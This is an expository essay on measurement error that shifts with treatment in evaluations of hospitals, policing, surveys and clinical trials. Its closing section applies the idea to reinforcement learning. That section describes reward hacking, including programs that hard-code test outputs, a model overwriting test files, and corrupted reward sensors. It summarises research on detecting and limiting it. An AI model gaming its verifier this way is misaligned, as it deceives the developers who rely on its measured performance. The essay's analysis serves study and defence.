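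e(1,1) − e(0,0) = [e(1,1) − e(1,0)] + [e(1,0) − e(0,0)].

The first bracket is responsive error, the difference that the treatment makes to the record at a given time. The second is coincident error, the change that would have happened without the treatment. Both make the record's relation to the truth differ between treated and untreated periods, so both count as differential error in before-and-after data. The evaluator can't distinguish them from the data alone and has to find out why the recording changed.

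Coincident and responsive error need different remedies. Assigning the policy by lottery removes coincident error, since a new form would affect treated and control hospitals alike, but it does not remove responsive error. Applying the old recording rule to both periods, as Ody and colleagues did, also removes coincident error of this kind, but it would not help if the penalty had led hospitals to exaggerate the first nine diagnoses. If another country copies the policy, responsive error is likely to recur, while the effect of an American claim form is not.

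An ordinary control group removes coincident error only if the change affects both groups equally. Here, patients with the targeted conditions had more diagnoses to list, so the longer form raised their predicted risk more than other patients'. A comparison using all the diagnoses would have counted part of this difference as an effect of the penalty.

The penalty might still have led hospitals to fill more of the extra space on the form, which would be responsive error. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier found that higher risk scores explained most of the fall in readmissions, but they could not determine why the scores had risen. Ody and colleagues think gaming is an unlikely explanation. The number of diagnoses jumped within two months, almost entirely among claims that had previously filled the form. The programme also did not count many diagnoses that a hospital recorded only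 during the targeted admission, so to benefit from exaggerating them, a hospital would have had to do so during earlier care.

Hospitals could also improve the record by keeping a returning patient for observation without formally admitting them. The register then shows no readmission, even though the patient needed hospital care again. This error is responsive if hospitals did it to avoid the penalty, but coincident if they did it because medical practice was changing everywhere.

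### Police numbers and recorded violence

A crime enters police statistics only if the police learn of it and record it. Between 1981 and 1999, police in England and Wales recorded only five or six of every ten offences that victims said had been reported, according to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018).

Extra officers may prevent some crimes and also record more of those that still happen. Suppose an area has 1,000 assaults a year, and the police hear of half and record 55% of those, or 275. After the area hires more officers, assaults fall to 900. The police still hear of half but now record 65% of those, or about 293. Recorded assaults have risen by 6% while actual assaults have fallen by 10%.

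Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, looked for this effect in 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. They estimated the effect of police numbers twice, once on recorded crime and once on crime in the British Crime Survey, which asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. The two estimates were similar for property crime, but for violent crime only the survey showed the full benefit of extra police. They describe the bias in the police figures as large.

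Police numbers also respond to crime, because governments may hire more officers where crime is rising. *Police numbers and crime rates* (2011), a review for the police inspectorate HMICFRS, cites an American study that found causation in both directions. *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime vs. The Effect of Police* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2009), an earlier version of the English study, addresses this by using only the difference between an area's actual police numbers and the numbers predicted by the government's police funding formula. This works if those differences did not depend on local crime.

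The 2009 version attributes this kind of bias to changes in how the police recorded violent incidents, not to changes in reporting by the public. People often explain it by saying that victims report more when there are more police to report to. If the 2009 version is right, encouraging victims to come forward equally everywhere would not remove the bias.

Part of the change in recording could have coincided with the increase in officers without being caused by it. In April 2002, early in the study period, a new national standard required police forces to record crime more consistently and to give more weight to the victim's account. This would not affect a comparison between areas if it changed recording equally everywhere, but it would if the forces that were gaining officers also adopted the standard sooner or more fully.

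The victim survey has errors too, because it has capped the number of repeated attacks it counts for any one victim and its sample misses some of the most vulnerable people. These errors would bias the comparison only if they changed with police numbers. Vollaard and Koning's Dutch study, *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution*, also used a victim survey and likewise found that more police reduced both property and violent crime.

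### Who controls the record

| Treatment | Who controls the record | Change in error | Recorded benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tougher sulphur limits in key regions | Power plants | Emissions become more understated | Too large |
| Payment per vaccinated child | Clinics and governments | Coverage becomes more overstated | Too large |
| Readmission penalty | Hospitals, on Medicare's form | Patients' recorded risk rises (coincident) | Too large |
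| More police | Police | Violence becomes less understated | Too small |
| Pollution campaign with automatic monitors | Cities, then central government | Pollution becomes less understated | Too small |

In the first two cases, the policy rewarded people for better figures that they produced themselves, and the error made the policy look better. The police also produced their own records, but the error made their work look worse because adding officers increased how much of the violence was recorded. The error also made the Chinese campaign look worse, because the campaign made false reporting harder.

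An evaluator therefore needs to know both who records the outcome and how the treatment changes recording to predict the direction of the error. A single programme can both increase and reduce recording. If a city hired more officers and also paid its police chief a bonus for lower recorded crime, the extra officers might record more assaults while the bonus encouraged them to record fewer, and the net error could be positive or negative.

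## Trials whose outcomes are self-reported or judged

The power plants and clinics that distorted official records stood to gain from a better figure, but error can also respond to a treatment when nobody is paid for the result. In many trials, participants report on their own lives or a doctor judges whether a patient has recovered. A treatment can change what participants remember, how they understand a question, what they are willing to admit and what they think the researchers hope to hear. It can also change what the doctor expects to see.

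### Farmers who misjudge their land

Treatment can change how accurately people report outcomes even when embarrassment plays no part. In the Kenyan farm experiment that Deutschmann and Tjernström analysed, treated farmers misreported their acreage less than the other farmers did. As a result, the estimated increase in maize output was about 43% using GPS measurements of acreage but only 17% using farmers' own reports.

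Treated farmers may have known their land better, for example if the programme had taught them to measure out seed by area. Abay, Barrett and colleagues (2022) gave randomly chosen farmers in Malawi GPS measurements of their plots to test the effect of such knowledge. Before farmers received the measurements, most of the error came from a tendency to overstate small plots and understate large ones, and another 18% came from rounding to half acres. Farmers who learned the true area corrected their reports only partly. Giving everyone accurate information may therefore not make reports equally accurate in both groups, so measuring the plots is safer.

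### Checking survey answers in Liberia

People have more reason to hide theft than to hide the size of a field. In *Measuring the measurement error*, Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016) checked survey answers in a trial with 999 very poor young men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived partly from petty crime. Separate lotteries offered half of the men eight weeks of group therapy and half of them $200, so some got both and some got neither. The therapy discouraged crime and drug use, so the researchers feared that men who had been through it would hide these behaviours and make it look more effective than it was.

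The study team randomly selected 297 of more than 4,000 follow-up surveys and sent local researchers, called validators, to check whether the answers were true. Starting within days of the survey, a validator visited the man who had answered it four times over ten days, for about three hours each time. Validators wore ordinary street clothes and joined in the man's day, for example by helping a scrap collector look for metal. They told true stories about a friend who had stolen to eat, or about their own periods of homelessness, and steered the conversation towards what the man had done in the two weeks before the survey. They looked for a direct admission, and used what they saw or heard from friends only as supporting evidence. Nobody told them the man's survey answers or which treatment he had received, and one of the study's authors reviewed every conclusion.

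The validators completed 240 of these checks. They asked about four sensitive behaviours (stealing, gambling, smoking marijuana and sleeping rough) and two ordinary expenses (going to a video club and paying to charge a phone). The table shows how many of each the average man had engaged in.

| Group | Sensitive behaviours, survey | Sensitive behaviours, validators | Expenses, survey | Expenses, validators |
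|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| Therapy only | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Cash only | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Therapy and cash | 1.13 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

Men who had received only cash hid more sensitive behaviour than the other groups, mainly gambling. In the survey 13% admitted to gambling, but validators found that 33% had gambled. They may not have wanted to admit gambling away the money. Men in the control group also seemed to hide some gambling (23% reported it and validators found 34%), while those who received both cash and therapy hid almost nothing. Therapy may have made men more comfortable discussing sensitive behaviour with people from the project.

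According to the full survey, therapy with cash reduced the number of sensitive behaviours by 0.40. The validated sample suggested that the treatment also raised reporting by 0.12 relative to the control group. Correcting for this difference increases the estimated reduction to 0.52, so the survey may have understated the benefit. But the 95% interval for the change in reporting runs from about −0.24 to +0.47. At the lower end, the true reduction would be only 0.16, and more than half of the 0.40 measured in the survey would be reporting error. The validation is good evidence against the large distortion the researchers feared, but it is too imprecise to show that the survey understated the effect.

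The results for spending were less favourable to the programme. Men in the control group left out the most expenses, perhaps because they hoped looking poor would qualify them for future help, although they did not exaggerate homelessness to the same degree. In the survey, cash alone appeared to raise the number of expenses by 0.08. The corrected estimate was −0.21 and not significantly different from zero, so the apparent gain may have come entirely from the control group's reporting.

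These conclusions depend on the validators having got closer to the truth than the survey did. If therapy led an extra 10% of men to hide theft from the survey, and 6% still hid it from the validators, comparing the two would reveal only 4 of the 10 percentage points of error. Validators may also have learned which treatment a man had received during hours of conversation with him, and their expectations could then have affected their conclusions.

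A check cost about $80 per man, compared with $70 for a survey, and the whole exercise took less than 3% of the research budget. Blattman and colleagues think they could have doubled the number of checks by surveying 3% fewer men. The extra checks would have been worthwhile because the trial's main result depended on what the men chose to admit.

### Estimating misreporting without a second measurement

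Some researchers try to estimate misreporting from the survey itself. *A Statistical Model for Misreported Binary Outcomes in Clustered RCTs* (Schochet, 2012) does this for a trial of Job Corps, an American residential training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Over four years, 29.0% of the treated group and 32.3% of the control group reported an arrest, a reduction of 3.3 percentage points. But Job Corps expels students who break its zero-tolerance rules, which may have made treated youths more inclined than the control group to hide an arrest.

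If no youth invents an arrest, the arrest rate reported in a survey is the true rate multiplied by the share of arrested youths who admit it. To separate these two factors, Schochet's model uses characteristics that predict arrest, such as sex, age, schooling and earlier arrests. Among youths at the very highest risk, the reported rate would approach 100% if everyone were honest, but would level off at 90% if a tenth of those arrested denied it. The model assumes a particular curve for the relationship between these characteristics and arrest, and attributes any ceiling below 100% to misreporting.

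The results depend on how the analyst sets up the model. The table gives two estimates of the effect for each version of the model. One divides reported arrest rates by estimated honesty rates, and the other takes the true arrest rates directly from the model.

| Version of the model | Misreporting, treated | Misreporting, control | Effect on arrests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 9.4% | 6.4% | −2.6 or −0.6 |
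| Without earlier arrests | 4.4% | 0.0% | −2.0 or −1.6 |
| Honesty may vary by race and ethnicity | 10.3% | 8.3% | −3.0 or −1.2 |

Every version suggests that treated youths hid more arrests and that the survey therefore exaggerated the benefit. But the difference in misreporting was statistically significant only in the second version. That version implies that no control youth hid an arrest, which is hard to believe because an earlier study found that only 80 to 90% of youths with known offences admit them. In the main version, the true effect could be most of the original 3.3 points or hardly any of it, depending on the estimate used.

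Schochet also tested the method on simulated data. When honesty varied widely between people and the model did not account for this, it estimated misreporting at 3 to 7%, although the true average was 20%. The model is a reasonable way to explore how much misreporting might matter, but a poor substitute for police records or a validation subsample.

Researchers can also plan for misreporting before a trial starts. Rosenman, Friedberg and Baiocchi (2021) developed a method for this in *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics*, after working on a trial of a programme to prevent sexual violence against schoolgirls in Nairobi. They assume each person has a fixed reporting habit. A truth-teller answers correctly, an underreporter always says no and an overreporter always says yes.

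In their worked example, 7% of girls would experience sexual violence in a year without the programme, and the programme halves this, a true reduction of 3.5 percentage points. Suppose 30% of the girls at risk are underreporters, and underreporters are equally common among the girls the programme would protect and those it would not. The reported rates are then 4.9% in the control group and 2.45% in the treated group, a reduction of only 2.45 points.

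Now suppose the same number of girls are underreporters, but all of them are girls whom the programme would protect. They might feel more ashamed because they think they could have prevented the violence. The control group still reports 4.9%, but the treated group reports 3.5%, so the recorded reduction shrinks to 1.4 points.

The error in this example is differential even though the programme does not change how any girl answers. Among girls who experienced violence, 70% report it in the control group and 100% in the treated group. The difference arises because the programme changed which girls experienced violence, and those who still did happened to be ones who would report it.

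Researchers rarely know how reporting habits are distributed, so Rosenman and colleagues set a limit on how uneven the distribution could be. A limit of 1.5 means that underreporters can be at most 1.5 times as common in any relevant group as they are on average. They then calculate the sample size needed in the worst case within that limit. In one example, a trial of a treatment that reduces an outcome by 10 points needs 612 people if everyone reports honestly. If 20% are underreporters, it needs up to 1,162 people when they are evenly spread, and about 7,000 with a limit of 1.5. The larger sample makes it easier to detect that the treatment works, but the estimated benefit is still too small.

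By design, the method excludes programmes that change how people report. Lessons on sexual violence, for example, could help girls recognise an assault or feel less ashamed to report it, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Researchers evaluating such programmes need a sensitivity analysis that lets the treatment affect reporting directly, such as VanderWeele and Li's.

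### What participants think the researcher wants

Participants who guess a study's purpose may try to help it succeed, a problem known as experimenter demand. They sometimes give false answers, but they may also change their behavior. If players in an experiment give more money to a stranger because they think the researcher wants generosity, the record of the gift is accurate but is a poor measure of how generous they would be if nobody were studying them.

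Researchers usually can't observe what participants have guessed about a study's purpose, so de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately create demand and measure the response. They tell some participants that they expect people to do more of something than usual, and tell others that they expect less. If participants tend to comply, and these messages are stronger than any hints already in the study, then average behaviour without demand lies between the two groups' averages.

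The same messages can put bounds on a treatment effect. Suppose a trial of parenting advice asks parents how many hours a week they read to their children, with these results:

| Message | Treated parents | Control parents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| "We expect more" | 5.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| "We expect less" | 4.8 hours | 3.9 hours |

The recorded effect is one hour. Without demand, the effect could be as small as 0.7 hours (4.8 − 4.1) or as large as 1.3 hours (5.2 − 3.9), so demand could explain part of the recorded effect but not all of it.

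de Quidt and colleagues used this method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money, choosing between risks and doing repetitive work. Messages stating what the researchers expected moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations between the two directions. The response ranged from almost nothing for unpaid work to 0.29 for returning money to a trusting partner. A stronger message, which said that participants would be doing the researchers a favour, produced an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations and a maximum of 1.06.

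They also tested whether paying people for performance made them work harder. With the weaker messages, the bounds on this effect were 0.07 standard deviations apart, about 11% of the effect. Even with the stronger messages, the bounds excluded zero.

These results suggest that demand is usually a small problem in such experiments, but it could matter when the treatment effect is also small. If each group's range were 0.13 standard deviations wide, the bounds on the treatment effect would be 0.26 apart. A recorded effect of 0.10 could then be entirely due to demand.

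It is less clear how well the figures apply to field trials. As a World Bank blog post points out, most of the participants worked on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had no personal relationship with the researchers. A man who has spent eight weeks with a therapist, or who hopes for a cash grant, may care much more about what the project's staff think of him. The messages also measure only the wish to please the researcher. They would not reveal errors caused by poor memory or by control participants understating their spending in the hope of getting help.

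### Assessors who know the treatment

When a doctor judges the outcome, researchers can try to prevent bias by blinding the doctor, which means not letting them know who received which treatment. The most direct way to find out whether blinding matters is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. The true outcomes are then the same in both assessments, so any difference between the two estimated effects must come from the assessments.

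Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials with usable results of this kind, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. For each trial they calculated

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors.

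The odds of treatment failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit than the blinded assessors did. The average was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

For example, suppose blinded assessors find that treatment has failed in 40% of the control group and 30% of the treated group. If unblinded assessors agree about the control group, a ratio of 0.64 means they see failure in about 22% of the treated group. They would report a benefit of about 18 percentage points instead of 10.

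In the trials, unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. If the unblinded assessors had been equally optimistic about both groups, the bias would have been much smaller.

Agreement between assessors was a poor guide to bias. In the 12 trials with data on this, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Across all the trials, changing the unblinded verdict for a median of only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Even a few disagreements can change the result if they all favour the treatment, because they don't cancel out as disagreements split equally in both directions mostly do.

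The size and direction of the bias varied greatly between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. The bias appeared larger for clearly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but the relationship with subjectivity was not statistically significant. Similar comparisons have found bias in other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales.

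A much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no such pattern. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, used 142 meta-analyses that together combined 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the effects found in trials with and without blinding. For subjective outcomes judged by an assessor, the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. An average exaggeration as large as 0.64 is well outside that interval.

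The first design compares two judgements of the same patients, so differences between patients or treatments can't explain the result. But the blinded and unblinded assessors sometimes had different professions, saw patients at different times or used different methods, such as photographs instead of direct examination. Every one of the 21 trials had at least one such problem. The trials were also unusual, as 15 of them studied surgery or another procedure, and researchers may be more likely to appoint two sets of assessors when they already suspect bias.

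MetaBLIND covers a broader range of trials, but blinded and unblinded trials can differ in many other ways. Suppose unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, giving a ratio of 0.80, but the unblinded trials also include patients whom the treatment helps less. If the difference in patients alone would give a ratio of 1.25, the two effects cancel and the comparison gives a ratio of 1. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several features of the trials, one at a time, but could not rule out this kind of confounding. They also had to count trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. If some of those trials had used blinded assessors, the comparison would have understated the difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

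Biases in opposite directions could also produce an average near 1. MetaBLIND had too little data to establish whether results varied more among unblinded trials. The study therefore recommends that researchers keep using blinding.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 47 studies, combined three sets of within-trial comparisons covering 83 trials. The ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). In the example above, this would turn a benefit of 10 points into about 13, not 18. Comparisons between trials gave a similar average of 0.82, but the only estimate that adjusted for other differences between trials was 1.04. It is fairly clear that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's judgement, but the typical effect is probably smaller than the first 21 trials suggested.

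Blinding is harder to evaluate when patients report their own outcomes. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment reported benefits 0.56 standard deviations larger than blinded patients did. In MetaBLIND, the ratio of odds ratios for unblinded patients was 0.91, but its interval from 0.61 to 1.34 allows for substantial bias in either direction. Even a reliable difference would not all be measurement error, because patients who know they have received a real treatment may expect to feel better and actually have less pain as a result. If the true outcome is the pain they feel, that reduction is a real effect of knowing about the treatment, and only the part of the difference due to politeness or wishful reporting is error.

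### Effects that depend on particular questions

Researchers can also introduce error when they choose the questions. In education trials, the people who develop or evaluate a programme often write the test. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, cite two large reviews in which such tests showed larger effects than independent tests did, by 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.27 in science. These gaps were about ten times as large as the differences between the programmes the reviews compared.

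A researcher's own test may concentrate on what the programme taught, but it may also contain material that only treated pupils have seen, such as a passage from the programme's workbook. Treated pupils then do better on those questions without a matching improvement in the wider skill, even if nobody intended to favour them.

Halpin and Gilbert separate the two kinds of improvement. The effect on the underlying skill, which they call impact, should also appear on other tests of that skill. An item-specific effect is a further change on one question that the change in skill does not explain. In a simple version of their model,

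average score on question i = aᵢ × average skill + bᵢ + cᵢ × T,

where T is 1 for treated pupils and 0 for the others. The number aᵢ is how strongly the question responds to skill, bᵢ is how easy it is and cᵢ is the item-specific effect. If cᵢ is zero for every question, the gains should follow a predictable pattern, with larger gains on questions that respond more strongly to skill.

Their check compares two estimates of impact from the same test. The ordinary estimate averages over all the questions, while the robust estimate gives little weight to questions whose gains are out of line with the rest. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the reported effect depends on which questions the researchers happened to include.

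Suppose a vocabulary test has ten questions that all respond equally to vocabulary. A reading programme raises the share of correct answers by 4 points on seven questions, and by 24 points on three questions whose words appeared in its workbook. The ordinary average gain is 10 points, while the robust estimate is close to 4. An evaluator interested in general vocabulary should prefer the robust estimate.

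The robust estimate is reliable when fewer than half of the questions have item-specific effects. If seven of the ten words had been in the workbook, the ordinary average would be 18 points and the robust estimate would be near 24, further from the true effect of 4. The check would still detect a difference, but finding out which group of questions to trust would require comparing the test with the workbook.

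Halpin and Gilbert applied the check to 34 sets of results from 22 randomised trials in 13 countries. Allowing for item-specific effects removed much of the difference between researchers' own tests and independent ones. They chose the trials because answers to individual questions were publicly available, so the results may not be typical. But it seems to be common for a treatment's effect to differ between questions. Halpin and Gilbert cite a separate analysis of trials in education, economics and health, which found significant differences of this kind on 46 of 73 outcome measures.

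The check needs no second test, but it works only if gains differ between questions. If all ten words had been in the workbook and pupils had gained 24 points on each, both estimates would be 24 and the check would not reveal the error. Detecting it would require testing words the programme had not taught.

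## Theory of reinforcement learning with faulty reward measurement

If a reading programme teaches every word on the test used to judge it, evaluators can't tell from the test results alone how much of the gain is real. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system on the same score they use to track its progress.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, its reward, for each. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that for a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The reward may come from a reward model, a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a verifier, an automatic check that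 compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests.

For example, a model might write eight answers to a mathematics question, and the verifier might accept three because their final number is right. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers like those three more likely and answers like the other five less likely. If one of the three was a lucky guess, this update reinforces guessing as much as sound reasoning.

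The terms of programme evaluation carry over as follows.

| Bonus scheme | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The bonus (treatment) | Training on the reward |
| Control schools | The model before training |
| A pupil's exam paper | The model's answer |
| Recorded pass (recorded outcome) | The verifier accepts the answer |
| Mastery to the pass standard (true outcome) | The answer is correct |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts |

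The decomposition of a recorded effect also applies here. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the "proxy gap" as a system's average measured reward minus its average true reward. This gap is the mean error, so measured reward rises by more than true reward whenever training widens it. A constant error cancels out, as it does in other evaluations. It also does not mislead the training, because if a judge gives every answer one point too many, the best answers still get the highest reward.

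### How a fixed verifier can produce differential error

Suppose a verifier runs each program on ten test inputs. Most wrong programs contain ordinary bugs and fail at least one test. The rest only list the correct outputs for those ten inputs, so they pass every test but fail on all other inputs. If these programs make up 5% of wrong programs before training and 20% afterwards, the verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 20%, even though its code is unchanged.

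The verifier still treats any given program the same way, but training changes which wrong programs the model writes. Coaching inflates exam scores by the same behavioural route. A developer who measured the verifier's error rate on the untrained model's answers would get 5%, which is accurate for that model but only a quarter of the rate for the trained model.

The same thing can happen when developers revise a model's prompt without changing its parameters. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations passing an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

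A system can instead alter the measuring process. If a model's program overwrites the test file, the same program can get a different result than it would have before, as when a teacher changes answer sheets. A developer can check for this by running an untouched copy of the verifier on the stored programs. The copy would reject a program that had passed only by overwriting the tests, but it would still accept the lists of outputs.

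Developers also change the measuring process when they repair a verifier partway through training. If they add stricter tests, measured reward may fall while the model improves, much as reported pollution rose in Chinese cities when automatic monitoring began. Wahi therefore distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from "co-adaptation", in which the evaluator and the trained policy change in response to each other.

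### A model of corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early general account of the problem. In one of its examples, a system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, getting a high score but losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

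In their model, an agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

observed reward = C_s(R(s)),

where C is the corruption function. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. In a state with a working sensor, it returns the true reward unchanged. C itself never changes, but the agent's choices determine how often it visits the states where C is wrong, so its average error can change with training.

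The model also covers an agent that hijacks its own reward signal, by treating the hijacked condition as one more state with a false reward. This simplifies the mathematics but hides the difference between exploiting a measurement and altering it. Everitt and colleagues list as an open question the case where the agent's actions can change the corruption function.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected had it known the true rewards from the start. The paper proves that if any true rewards are possible, and so is any corruption function (the function that turns true rewards into observed ones), every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

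The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent behaves identically in the two worlds, so its true rewards in them add up to 1 at every step. An agent that averages 0.9 in one world therefore averages 0.1 in the other. By this argument, a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead is no safer, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

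Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a record with no assumed connection to the truth can't be informative. Their next result is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, they construct cases with n risky states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 out of a possible 1 when there are 100 risky states. The agent explores, finds the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt, and stays there.

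An agent designed to treat observed reward only as evidence about true reward does equally badly in these cases. Its design assumes that some states are corrupt, but it cannot find out which, so it too settles on whichever state looks best.

### Cross-checking and less selective choice

More information can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so a robot that gets a false reading in the shower never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

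Suppose at most k states give false information. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states, and its average regret then falls to zero over time. Feedback from a safe state works like an exam run by outside supervisors. Without a safe state, the agent can rely on a majority vote. With k = 2, five observations are enough, because at least three are correct and agree with one another. The vote is reliable only if no more than k states are corrupt, so it would fail if all five reports shared one flaw.

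If no such feedback is available, an agent can still limit the damage by being less selective. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of taking the highest. If a fraction x of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √x)².

With one corrupt state in a thousand, that is about 0.06. The agent accepts a slightly lower observed reward so that it usually ends up in a state where the observed reward is accurate.

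Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid where one square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four other squares had a true reward of 0.9. The table compares a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, with a quantilising agent whose threshold was 0.8.

| Good squares | Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
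| 1 | Quantilising | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Quantilising | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four good squares, the two agents have the same observed reward but very different true rewards. With only one good square, quantilising at this threshold hardly helps, because good options no longer outnumber the corrupt one. A threshold of 0.2 did better in that case, with an average true reward of 0.38, but an agent that sees only observed rewards cannot tell which threshold is best.

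### When reward rises and correctness falls

Everitt and colleagues ask how badly an agent could do in the worst case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask how error grows during training, for the kind of training now common in mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their verifier never changes, and it accepts every correct answer along with some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

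correct answers = p(1 − q)

accepted errors = pq.

The average reward is p, so training raises p, but q can rise or fall. In the bonus scheme, recorded passes rise from 43% to 56% and correctness rises from 40% to 45%, but q also rises, from about 7% to 20%.

A rising q is therefore not enough to make performance worse. Correctness falls while reward rises, which researchers call reward hacking, when

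p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers are accepted. Suppose p is 60% and q is 30%, so 42% of answers are correct. If further training raises p by one point, it adds about 0.7 points of correctness. If q also rises by one point, that subtracts 0.6 points, and the model still improves slightly. If q rises by two points instead, that subtracts 1.2 points and correctness falls, but a chart of the reward looks the same in both cases.

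### Two forces that change the share of errors

Moya and colleagues then work out what drives q. Training can be pictured as moving the model's parameters in some direction. Let c be the direction that most quickly makes correct answers more likely, in proportion to how common they already are. Let e be the same for accepted errors, and r for rejected answers. Then q rises exactly when

(e − c)·(c − r) + q|e − c|² > 0.

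The dot is a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.

The term q|e − c|², the "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors earn reward, so training moves the parameters towards producing more of them, and this effect is stronger when they make up more of the accepted answers. In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. If the accepted error is already more likely than the correct answer, training increases its probability relative to the correct answer's, even though both earn the same reward.

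The other term, which Moya and colleagues call "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if it favours correct answers over accepted errors. Suppose correct programs differ from rejected ones mainly in producing the expected outputs on the test inputs. Programs that merely list those outputs do this too, perhaps more reliably, so leakage could be positive. If correct programs differ mainly in working through the problem step by step, learning to do so would make programs that list outputs rarer, and leakage would be negative.

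Moya and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated problems where they could calculate every probability exactly. In every run, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of answers. When 10% of these initially accepted answers were wrong, reward and correctness both rose. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

They also kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which altered the leakage.

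| Leakage at start | Hack bias at start | Sum | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises for longer, then falls |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rises throughout |

In all three cases, the verifier accepts 37.5% of wrong answers before training, so even a developer who had measured that rate perfectly couldn't have predicted whether training would help. George Baker's model of bonuses implies something similar about tests that are accurate in ordinary years.

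### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Training produces a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter change. Moya and colleagues prove that this record can't guarantee the detection of wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The verifier could give the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Training would then make the same changes and leave the same record in both cases, so an alarm based on that record would go off equally often in each, and a longer record wouldn't help.

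Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not tell us which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of program, and only one kind works. The record would be the same whichever kind worked. Any automatic correction that makes one kind rarer would remove errors in one case and correct programs in the other, so no method that relies on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct answers. The argument resembles the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, and the exam register, where very different true pass rates could produce the same 56%.

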